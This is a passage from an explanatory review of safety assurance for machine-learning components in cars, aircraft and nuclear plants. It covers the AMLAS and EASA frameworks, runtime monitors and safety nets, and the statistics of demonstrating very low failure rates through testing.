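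Safety engineers start with the whole car, working out how a missed pedestrian could lead to an injury and what the detector must do to prevent it. In this case, the detector must identify people on or near the crossing, and locate them correctly, when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement would be the same for any technology. Engineers can relax it if a separate radar or an attentive driver would catch the detector's mistakes, but they have to allow for drivers who trust the machine too much.

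In the second stage, developers turn the requirement into numbers they can check. The York guidance suggests that the box around a pedestrian should be no more than 10 percent larger than necessary in any dimension. It also suggests that the detector should place features within five pixels of their true position and identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Developers have to choose numbers that reflect the danger of each error, because an ordinary accuracy score treats all errors alike. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is far more dangerous than reading it as 30 mph.

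The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Aerial photographs are irrelevant to a camera mounted on a car, for instance. Completeness is harder to achieve. A sign reader that has to handle 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction faces

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

Most projects will lack pictures of some combinations, and developers have to list what is missing and explain why the system is still safe. Accurate labels can matter as much as more data. In a study of eye scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30 percent fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

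In stage four, developers train the detector and record the reasons for their main choices. They usually train several candidates and test them on data held back from training. When a candidate fails, it is often hard to tell what to change. If most of the failures occur in bright sunlight, the developers may return to stage three and collect more pictures taken in those conditions.

In the fifth stage, people who did not build the detector try to break it, using data its developers have never seen. They look for difficult combinations of conditions, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road, and add mathematical proofs where they can. The data stays secret because developers who know the test pictures can train a network to pass them without fixing the underlying weakness.

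The last stage is installation. If the developers assumed daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Engineers must also design the car to cope with the mistakes they expect. In one of the York examples, the detector is required to be right 80 percent of the time, and the car follows the majority verdict over several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right in about 94 percent of cases:

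0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.942

The real improvement would probably be smaller, because errors in neighbouring frames tend to be correlated.

AMLAS helps a certification engineer find the weak step in an argument, but it does not supply the missing methods. Developers have to get the tolerable risk from another source. They also have to work out how to show that the test platform resembles the real one, and that any mathematical model used in a proof matches the real network and its surroundings. They could finish all six stages with an accuracy of 0.93 and still not know how many injuries to expect per hour of driving.

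### Europe's rules for aviation

EASA has built its rules around a similar process, called learning assurance. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explained that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from how developers chose the data and trained the model. Engineers often draw the process as a W, which is the usual V with an extra dip in the middle for data and training. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies this approach to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data, and describes the operating domain in more detail than earlier descriptions for the same use.

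The agency published its first guidance, for systems that assist a person, in 2021 (Aviation Today, 2021). Its current plan, the AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023, sorts AI into levels by how much the human still does. These levels of autonomy are separate from the software levels A to E. Level 0 is background data processing with no link to decisions. The runway sign reader described earlier would fit into the other levels roughly as follows.

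| EASA level | Who acts | Runway sign example | Where EASA covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The human, with help from the system | Shows the sign to the pilot | First proposed rules, November 2025 |
| 2: cooperation | The system, under human oversight | Brakes before a holding position while the pilot supervises | First proposed rules, November 2025 |
| 3: advanced automation | The system, with little or no human intervention | Helps an aircraft taxi itself | Concept paper, June 2026 |

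EASA published the first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It wrote them in response to the European Union's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover both supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet published its responses.

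The concept paper came out in draft on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts. The paper is the last one planned under the current roadmap, and the agency intends it to guide later rules.

A second proposal will adapt the general standards to individual areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and intends to extend the framework to generative AI later. The current phase of the roadmap runs until 2027, according to a timeline published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency.

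European regulators have let some learned systems proceed before this work is finished. When a project has a feature that existing rules do not cover, they can write extra requirements for it, called a special condition. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority published one for machine learning because the specifications for small aeroplanes did not deal with it adequately. EASA reported in its roadmap that its first two concept papers were already guiding certification projects through special conditions. The 2025 proposal also allows for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", as quoted in AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. In practice, EASA approves some projects while it does the groundwork, and asks for more evidence as the risk rises.

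Nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada took a similar position in a joint 2024 paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They tied the scrutiny a system needs to the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy, and advised developers to build on established nuclear engineering practice. The paper contains principles for designers and operators, but much less about how to test a particular network.

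### Who does the groundwork

Waiting for better methods makes sense only if someone is developing them. Participants in the NSF workshop doubted that companies would do enough, because it is hard to make money from safety, and concluded that governments should fund academics to do the work. Many participants were academics who already had such funding, so they had an interest in that conclusion. Their point about incentives is still plausible, at least for basic methods that a company's competitors could also use.

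In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (2021), Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada had earlier tried to find out whether the safety work was being neglected. They began with an "uneasy feeling" that engineers were adopting machine learning faster than anyone was checking it. They searched 16 conferences and journals in safety, software engineering and machine learning, and found 140 relevant papers from 2015 to 2020.

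Of these papers, 38 used machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems and 36 studied the safety of systems that contained it, so the expected gap between building learned systems and checking them was only two papers. A further group of 74 used machine learning to analyse safety, for example by looking for patterns in accident records. Some papers counted in more than one group.

The researchers suspected that their search had missed many papers, because someone writing about self-driving cars may not put the word "safety" in the title. So they searched two transport conferences for machine learning terms alone. They found no papers in six years on the safety of systems with learned parts at one conference, and only a couple at the other. This search is not directly comparable with the original one, since dropping the safety terms lets in many more papers about applications,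 but finding none in six years is still striking for a conference on intelligent vehicles.

Askarpour and colleagues concluded that their suspicion would have been correct before 2020, when the number of safety papers increased, and that it still looked correct for cars. Their counts show research habits at the time, not whether the research solved anything. Four years later, the committee found most of the main problems still open, so the increase in papers had not been enough to solve them.

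### Objections to waiting

One objection is that the research has no natural end, so a regulator who waited for settled methods for every technique might never approve anything. The committee named ten gaps without stating how small each must become before deployment could begin. New techniques also create new work. AMLAS was written mainly for components that train once on labelled examples. Four years later, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) had to adapt it for programs that learn by trial and error, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Because such a program generates its own data as it acts, they replaced the fixed data sets with plans for training, testing and verification.

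Supporters can reply that each role needs its own standard of readiness. EASA wants the amount of assurance work to match the risk and how far people rely on the system. It suggests that a software tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. On this view, a runway sign display could be ready years before a self-taxiing aircraft. This is a good reply, but it gives up much of the original position, because supporters who accept approval one role at a time are no longer waiting for the field to mature. They then differ from people who favour limited use now mainly over how much evidence the first use requires.

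Another objection is that some evidence can come only from real operation. Hawkins and colleagues offer a partial solution called shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in real conditions while an established one stays in charge. They also describe a hospital trial in which an eye-disease system advises doctors for six months while the doctors make every diagnosis. Developers can learn a lot about a system's errors this way before anyone depends on it, but less about what happens later, when doctors or drivers are used to it and check it less carefully.

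Critics also point out that waiting means going without the benefits. EASA accepts that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not. People who want reliability work first can answer that a claimed benefit needs evidence too. If a company cannot measure how often its detector misses pedestrians, it cannot know whether its cars will prevent more deaths than they cause.

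That answer is convincing for a system that replaces a person, but much less so for one that only adds a warning and leaves every existing protection in place. An extra runway alarm could do harm mainly by giving false alarms or tempting pilots to look out of the window less. Engineers can study both effects in a flight simulator without knowing how to verify a large network, so it is hard to see why such an alarm should wait for the whole research agenda.

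## The view that limited use can begin now behind safeguards

Supporters of early use would start with a role such as an extra runway alarm, where a failure does little harm. They would surround the learned component with conventional equipment that limits any damage, and give it a larger role only as evidence from service builds up.

Reviewers who hold this view mainly argue that the system as a whole has to be safe, even if its learned component is not. Engineers already use fail-safe design to keep an aircraft safe when ordinary parts fail. These reviewers would treat a neural network that misreads some signs in camera images as another part that sometimes fails.

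Some cautious organisations accept much of this reasoning. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. People who put reliability work first would take that as a reason to wait, but the regulators concluded that designers may have to get reliability from the equipment around the component. If conventional equipment restricts the AI to safe outputs, an error matters much less. Parnas's exception, for a program that only ranks landing sites already known to be safe, works the same way. The regulators also warned that some failures would be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify.

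The case for starting small is strong because safety requirements rise steeply with the severity of a possible failure. Aviation rules allow a minor failure condition to occur about a million times as often as a catastrophic one, so evidence that is far too weak for flight controls may be ample for an advisory display. Limited use can also bring immediate benefits. The three nuclear regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed container in which people handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. A machine doing this work might have a negligible chance of damaging the container and would spare workers a dose of radiation.

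According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), developers can resolve the last uncertainty about a self-driving car only by running it at scale, but they cannot justify doing so while they are so uncertain. Staged deployment also offers a way out of this problem by keeping the first exposure small. In the stages that *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes, companies begin with pilots in a narrow area, perhaps on low-speed loops in fair weather, often with a safety driver or a remote operator. They later offer paid service in a wider domain, with tighter reliability targets and approval city by city.

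*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a more formal version of this approach from earlier research, called "confidence bootstrapping". Each stretch of safe driving supports a cautious prediction about a limited stretch ahead, and the operator bases its deployment plan on that prediction.

### Containing an unreliable component

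The most common safeguard is a runtime monitor with a simpler fallback. Salako and Muhammad describe a car built this way. The learned system, called the "doer", proposes a path. A "checker" compares the path with safety limits and either allows it or hands control to a "fallback", which brings the car to a low-risk state, for example by stopping it.

Engineers try to keep monitors simple so that they can show that the monitors work. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle with a laser and compares it with the robot's braking distance. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs

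2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre

so the monitor must stop it before an obstacle comes that close, with some margin for delay. The monitor does not have to recognise what the obstacle is.

This is harder for a car. A car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple laser signal cannot distinguish the two. A car that stopped for everything would be almost unusable. Adding a camera would let the monitor recognise pedestrians, but this requires another learned network, which has the same weakness the monitor was supposed to guard against.

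*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, can avoid accidents independently of the learned system and can pass conventional verification. It calls them only part of the solution, because the problem of assessing systems that need extremely low failure rates remains.

Designers also have to decide what the monitor should detect. According to *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), monitors should detect danger to the system, whereas existing methods detect wrong outputs from the component. Many wrong outputs are harmless, such as when a car labels a van as a lorry, and a monitor that reacted to all of them would keep triggering the fallback unnecessarily.

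Redundant sensors are another safeguard. The National Academies committee suggests adding radar and lidar, which can perform well when camera-based recognition fails. Ferreira and colleagues agree that a backup sensor can help when the camera is faulty, but they do not think it helps when a familiar kind of object takes an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned lorry, or a pedestrian in winter clothes if the network was trained on summer pictures. That seems right if the system has to identify the object, but a lidar that detects something solid in the road may be enough if the system only has to brake.

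A component can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a network reads 1,000 signs and gets 30 wrong. If it declines to answer on the 100 signs with the lowest confidence, and 24 of the errors are among them, only 6 errors remain in 900 answers, and the error rate falls from 3 percent to 0.67 percent. But networks can be wrong with high confidence. If only 3 of the 30 errors were among those 100 signs, abstaining would remove a tenth of the answers and leave the error rate at 3 percent.

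When a model abstains, something else must also take over. Ferreira and colleagues advise that the response to a new kind of object should not depend on a better guess about what it is. The system can slow down, for example, but should not rely on running the same network again. It is usually acceptable for a pilot's display to go blank. As a related safeguard, carmakers turn off automated driving features in higher-risk situations.

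### When safeguards share a weakness

Designers often estimate the benefit of a monitor by multiplying two failure rates. Suppose a component errs on 3 percent of demands, where a demand is one occasion on which it has to respond, and a monitor misses 0.1 percent of the errors. If the monitor's misses are independent of what caused the error, the share of demands that go wrong is

0.03 × 0.001 = 0.00003, or 0.003 percent

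In a million demands, the component makes 30,000 errors and 30 get past the monitor.

Now suppose that 5 percent of the component's errors come from conditions that also blind the monitor, such as low sun shining into a camera that both of them use. The monitor still catches 99.9 percent of the other errors. The share of demands that go wrong becomes

0.03 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.15 percent

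About 1,530 errors now get through, roughly fifty times the original 30. Improving the monitor elsewhere would hardly help, because 1,500 errors would remain even if it caught everything outside the shared blind spot. To bring the total down to 60, the designers would have to shrink the blind spot from 5 percent of the errors to about 0.1 percent. Testing may not reveal the problem either. If the test images contain no low sun, the monitor will appear to miss only 0.1 percent of errors.

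Reviewers argue so much about independence because two networks can share a sensor, similar training data or a designer's mistaken assumption. Some scenes are also hard for any camera system. Ferreira and colleagues expect deliberate attacks to fool general-purpose monitors too.

The runway sign reader shows how hard it is to remove every shared cause of failure. Dmitriev and colleagues developed its two networks separately and specified different hardware for each. But both networks depend on the aircraft's single forward-facing camera. If dirt on the lens hides a sign, both may report nothing, and the monitor will find no disagreement. An independent source of position, such as satellite navigation combined with an airport map, would not have that weakness.

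### The person as a safeguard

Many proposals rely on a person who can override the machine. This works best when the machine is slow or its mistakes are obvious. People are much worse at monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

If a detector misses one sign in 5,000, and a pilot passes two such signs on each of 250 flights a year, the detector will fail in front of that pilot about once in ten years. Between failures, the pilot gets thousands of correct alerts and almost no practice at noticing a missing one. The three nuclear regulators warn that operators may become complacent and stop monitoring a system that usually works well, which makes them an ineffective backup. This is another failure of independence, because the person's chance of missing an error depends on how reliable the machine has been, and improving the detector may make the pilot less attentive.

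Opaque systems are harder for people to supervise. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and recognise when it malfunctions, but they cannot do that with a neural network. They may also have too little time to check its output. The regulators distinguish AI whose output people can check before anyone acts on it, such as a tool that helps to design a safety system, from AI that controls a plant directly. An engineer could spend a week checking the design tool's output, but when AI controls the plant, an accident may be over before anyone can finish checking.

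The regulators suggest alarms for questionable performance, clear procedures for handing over control, and training in recognising AI failures. These measures help, but a designer's safety calculation should still assume that the operator will catch few of the AI's errors, unless tests with real operators show how often they catch rare ones.

### Safety nets

One design avoids the question of independence by finding all the component's errors in advance. It comes from work on ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Each system looks up its advice in a table of possible encounters. The raw table is hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version for drones needs at least 4 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can imitate the table in much less space, but it will sometimes give the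 wrong advice, which could steer an aircraft towards the other one.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, replaced the large table with a network and a small table of corrections for the network's known errors. They trained the network on every entry and held none back for testing, because it only needed to memorise the table. They then ran the network on every entry again and, wherever its advice was wrong, stored the right advice in the small table. In operation, the program rounds the current situation to the nearest entry, checks the small table for it, and uses the network only if the entry isn't there.

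The researchers, all at the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems. The numbers of situations and stored errors below are calculated from their published figures.

| | Left and right turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | About 2.15 million | About 36.5 million |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
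| Errors stored | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for stored errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems gave the table's advice in every situation checked. This is the clearest support for the claim that a safe system can contain an unreliable component, since a component that was wrong more than 2 percent of the time became part of a system with no errors against its specification. Christensen and colleagues note that even the worst network would work, although it would need a bigger table of errors. The program is also fast enough, since the aircraft needs new advice once a second and the program takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation.

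But the guarantee covers only the listed situations, and real aircraft will often be in situations that fall between them. The turning system has 41 values for each angle, or one about every nine degrees if they are evenly spaced, and nobody has shown that rounding to the nearest one is always safe. An earlier version of the method proved agreement across continuous regions, but only for a smaller problem. The simplified turning system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Covering the full range of conditions would take about 1.2 billion situations for each network, compared with 53,792 in the simplified system.

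The memory savings are also less impressive than they look, because Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for a much fuller system. A plain list storing the right advice for each situation in one byte would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, which is less than either safety net uses. They expect more efficient storage to cut the system for climbs and descents to about 20 MiB. The advantage might grow with a full-sized table, but they have not yet built one.

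The method works only if engineers already have the right answer for every input. They have these answers for collision avoidance because the lookup table existed before the neural network. No such table exists for camera images, so a safety net cannot make a pedestrian detector safe.

### From a safety target to a network's score

When engineers cannot list every input, they have to work out how often the network may fail. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs at airports. Pai, an engineer with the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, considered only the pilot alerts, not the automatic braking.

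The pilots still watch for signs themselves, so a faulty alert counts as a minor failure and may occur at most once per thousand flight hours. Pai divided that limit among the system's parts as an earlier study had, assuming four-hour flights with two signs each. The learned component's share is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The next step is to turn this into a requirement for single images. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system has to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, which uses up about 46 metres, and the aircraft needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system uses 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses 10 percent of images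 and each miss is independent, the chance of failure is

792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ + smaller terms for 8 to 12 misses ≈ 0.00005

where 792 is the number of ways to choose 7 images out of 12. That is one failure in 20,000, four times better than the target. The network could miss up to 12.4 percent of images and still meet it. Pai therefore requires the network to find the sign in at least 90 percent of the images that contain one.

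This result suggests that the gap between 97 percent and one in a billion matters less for this role. A network that is right nine times out of ten could be good enough, because a failure is minor and the system combines 12 attempts.

But images from the same video are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. If the network either found a sign in all 12 images or missed it in all 12, a 10 percent miss rate would mean missing one sign in 10, which is 500 times the target. Even if glare made only 1 percent of signs undetectable in every frame, the system would miss at least one sign in 100, or 50 times the target, while the network could still score above 90 percent.

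Pai answers that engineers may use the independence assumption to set the requirements but not to verify that a system meets them. This is sound as long as they test whole sequences of images against the limit of one missed sign in 5,000. Pai also argues that the requirements are the minimum needed, because random errors fall between perfect behaviour and the worst case. This is less convincing for the 90 percent figure, since correlated errors are worse than random ones and a network could reach 90 percent but still miss too many signs. Pai says that leaving out false alarms also made the requirements too optimistic.

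Even a modest role may need a lot of data. Pai's method needs 26,393 independent images to estimate the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being further off. Dmitriev and colleagues' table lists 552 images for their sign reader, 48 of which show snow. Pai's figure is deliberately pessimistic, but a certification engineer would probably want more than 48 images of snow before trusting the system in winter.

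### How far approval has gone

The runway sign reader is one of the best-documented attempts to fit a learned component into the existing aviation rules. It is a research demonstration, and no regulator has approved it. In their level D analysis, Dmitriev and colleagues aimed to make learned components usable immediately, without new regulations, because the committees that write standards can take many years. They proposed training the network during system design, then giving it to programmers as a detailed specification to turn into code. This places the unreadable weights among the detailed requirements that are not checked at level D.

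The level C version followed, but the team left the self-taxiing role for future work. Similarly, Christensen and colleagues accept that developers have fitted some learned systems into conventional processes up to level C, but consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level.

In the nuclear industry, the question has been whether the rules would permit AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides in June 2023. The resulting report, published in October 2024, found the existing framework "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI, though some areas may need clarification.

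The Southwest Research Institute carried out the analysis. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the institute found potential gaps in 71 guides, or about one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories.

| Gap | What the guides leave open |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Whether AI may do something that a guide assumes a person will do |
| Special computations | How to evaluate a calculation that uses AI |
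| Testing before operation | What extra tests AI needs, such as tests of malfunctions and fail-safe design |
| Habitability | Whether control-room rules should focus on protecting equipment if a plant runs itself |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Whether AI may replace people in routine checks (the largest category) |
| Safety software | What to add to software guidance that is otherwise adequate |
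| Radiation safety support | Whether AI may do work that the guides reserve for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | Whether operators should train for functions that AI performs, and be able to take them over |

Most of the regulations require an action without specifying who or what performs it, so AI rarely conflicts with them. The clearest exceptions are the rules on modeling emergency core cooling and metal fracture, which call for models based on physics.

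"Generally sufficient" describes the rules, not the technology. A company may apply to use AI under the existing rules, but it must still show that its system is safe. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, says that the regulations are flexible enough but that it "gets a little more nuanced" to verify qualities such as explainability.

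An NRC working group later discussed nine options for dealing with the gaps and placed both new rulemaking and making no changes among the least preferred (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). It recommended issuing guidance in phases, starting with specific topics such as online monitoring. Dennis noted that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. The group's assessment supports the view that limited use need not wait for new regulations, but not the idea that reviewers already know what evidence to ask for.

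### When the role grows

Critics of early use worry that a company will get approval for a limited, harmless function, people will come to rely on it, and the system will end up doing a more dangerous job without another review. The three nuclear regulators describe how an operator might train a camera system to detect fires in an auxiliary building that has no safety function, then reuse it in a room full of safety equipment. The lighting and equipment could differ, and the developers may not have followed the standards required for the second room.

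The AI's role can also prove more important than it first appeared. In another of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which can force the reactor to shut down too and puts unnecessary stress on its protection systems. A reviewer who looked only at the turbine might have classed the AI as unrelated to safety.

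Supporters reply that approval should apply to a role and its conditions, so that changing either requires a new review. The sign reader, for example, faced stricter objectives and a redesign when it moved from a display to an alarm. This reply works well for changes that someone has to submit to a regulator, but it leaves open how much of the old evidence should count in the new review.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to calculate this. In the example, a self-driving car has operated through autumn and winter in one city and will now operate there through spring and summer. An assessor is 90 percent confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. The assessor also starts 80 percent confident that, in each season, the car fails in no more than one driving scenario in 10,000. The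 assessor needs to support the claim that the car will fail in no more than one scenario in 1,000 in the new season.

After 200 scenarios without failure in the new season, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises this to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more from the new season would. In this example, old evidence is therefore worth about an eighth as much as new evidence, and adding more of it would raise confidence only slightly.

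The example also moves from winter to easier summer conditions. Companies that expand a car's use usually move to harder conditions, such as from fair weather to snow, and an assessor could not then claim 90 percent confidence that the new conditions are no worse. The calculation assumes that the car has not changed, so it does not yet cover software updates.

The evidence also has to be detailed enough to use. When a monitor makes a car brake, engineers can find out whether the braking was necessary only by reconstructing from recorded data what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad found that records that count a monitor's failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A company that plans to widen a system's role later therefore has to keep records with this level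 of detail from the first day.

The harder problem is that pilots can come to rely more on the display without any change to the equipment. If they gradually stop looking for runway signs because the display is nearly always right, they are using it for a job that its level D approval never covered, and no one has applied for approval of that use. A regulator could require airlines to measure how often pilots notice a wrong or missing sign in simulator sessions, and withdraw the approval if they stop noticing.

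## How much evidence testing and service can supply

Simulator sessions could show fairly quickly how often pilots overlook a wrong sign, because people often make such slips. Rare failures are much harder to measure. To show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers have to run it for more than a billion hours. Much of the disagreement about readiness comes from this limit.

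### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), where e is about 2.718. After n hours with no failure, engineers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The borderline rate satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

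Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the true rate, which may be far lower, but the test provides no grounds for claiming that it is.

| Permitted failures per hour | Aviation severity grade | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running nonstop | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
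| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A system that only just met the bottom limit would probably fail this test. It would average three failures in three billion hours, so it would have a 5 percent chance of having none. For a 90 percent chance, its failure rate would need to be about 28 times lower than the limit. If it failed once, the engineers would need about 4.7 billion hours in total instead of 3 billion.

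The upper rows are far less demanding, which helps the case for starting with modest roles. Pai's sign alert is allowed to miss one sign in 5,000 taxi operations, so 15,000 operations without a miss would be enough. A hundred aircraft, each making eight a day, could complete them in under three weeks. But the rule holds only if the test conditions match real use, the system stays the same throughout, and somebody notices every failure.

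### Two papers from 1993

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, engineers at NASA, looked for ways to shorten this testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Running many copies at once helps, but even 10,000 copies would need 34 years to reach three billion hours. Engineers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli found that this too takes impractically long when the target is below about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

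Butler and Finelli also considered building several versions of a program. If three versions each failed in one hour out of 1,000, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together in one hour out of a billion. But Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could confirm the independence. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. If shared mistakes made all three versions fail together once in a million hours, the system would fail 1,000 times as often as its target allows. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system.

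Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a clean run should lead anyone to expect, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Take an assessor who starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, this assessor should put its chance of surviving another t hours at

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

which is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand faultless hours therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion requires a billion already completed. Littlewood and Strigini went on to consider other evidence, such as good development practice, mathematical proof and experience with similar products. They concluded that none of it could fill so large a gap, and preferred designs that demand less of the software.

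Both arguments apply to conventional software as much as to neural networks. Regulators still let airliners fly with computerised controls because they accept disciplined development in place of the missing hours of testing and service. Learned components are in a worse position because much of that development process, such as tracing each requirement to the code, is missing too.

### Counting road deaths

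People crash cars far more often than airliners crash, so a car that only has to match human drivers has a much easier target. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, worked out how much driving would show that it had done so in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need

3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

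without a death to show that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years.

Real fleets will eventually have deaths, which increases the number of miles needed. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that was actually 20 percent safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it was safer at all, and the hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive that far. Injury rates can be tested in far fewer miles because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be as strong evidence about the injury rate as 275 million miles without a death would be about the death rate.

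Kalra and Paddock assumed that failures are independent, that the cars don't change during the test, and that the test miles resemble those used to calculate the national figure. Their fleet size was only an illustration, and real fleets are now larger. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, would need about 20 years to drive 300 million miles at 50,000 rides a week. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and would cover that distance in about a year and a half.

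### Starting from a prior belief

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian methods use what engineers knew before the test began. An assessor states a prior, which is a belief about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results.

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a system fails once in a billion hours, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in a million. A system with the higher failure rate would have only a 5 percent chance of running for three million hours without failing, so a failure-free run of that length raises the assessor's confidence from 90 to 99.4 percent. The rule of three would require a thousand times as much testing.

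This saving depends heavily on how often the assessor assumes a substandard system would fail. If the assumed rate is once in 100 million hours, the same three million hours raise the assessor's confidence only from 90 to 90.2 percent. The test cannot show which assumed rate is right, because a run without failures is likely under both.

A more cautious method asks the assessor for only part of a prior and assumes the worst about the rest. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applied it to self-driving cars. Take an assessor who is 90 percent sure that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour and wants to be 95 percent sure that it is at most 10⁻⁸. The least favourable belief that fits this description puts the other 10 percent just above 10⁻⁸. Testing has to raise the odds from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1, which takes

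ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (10⁻⁸ − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 83 million hours

compared with 300 million under the rule of three. An assessor who starts only 50 percent sure would need about 327 million hours, so a weak prior saves nothing.

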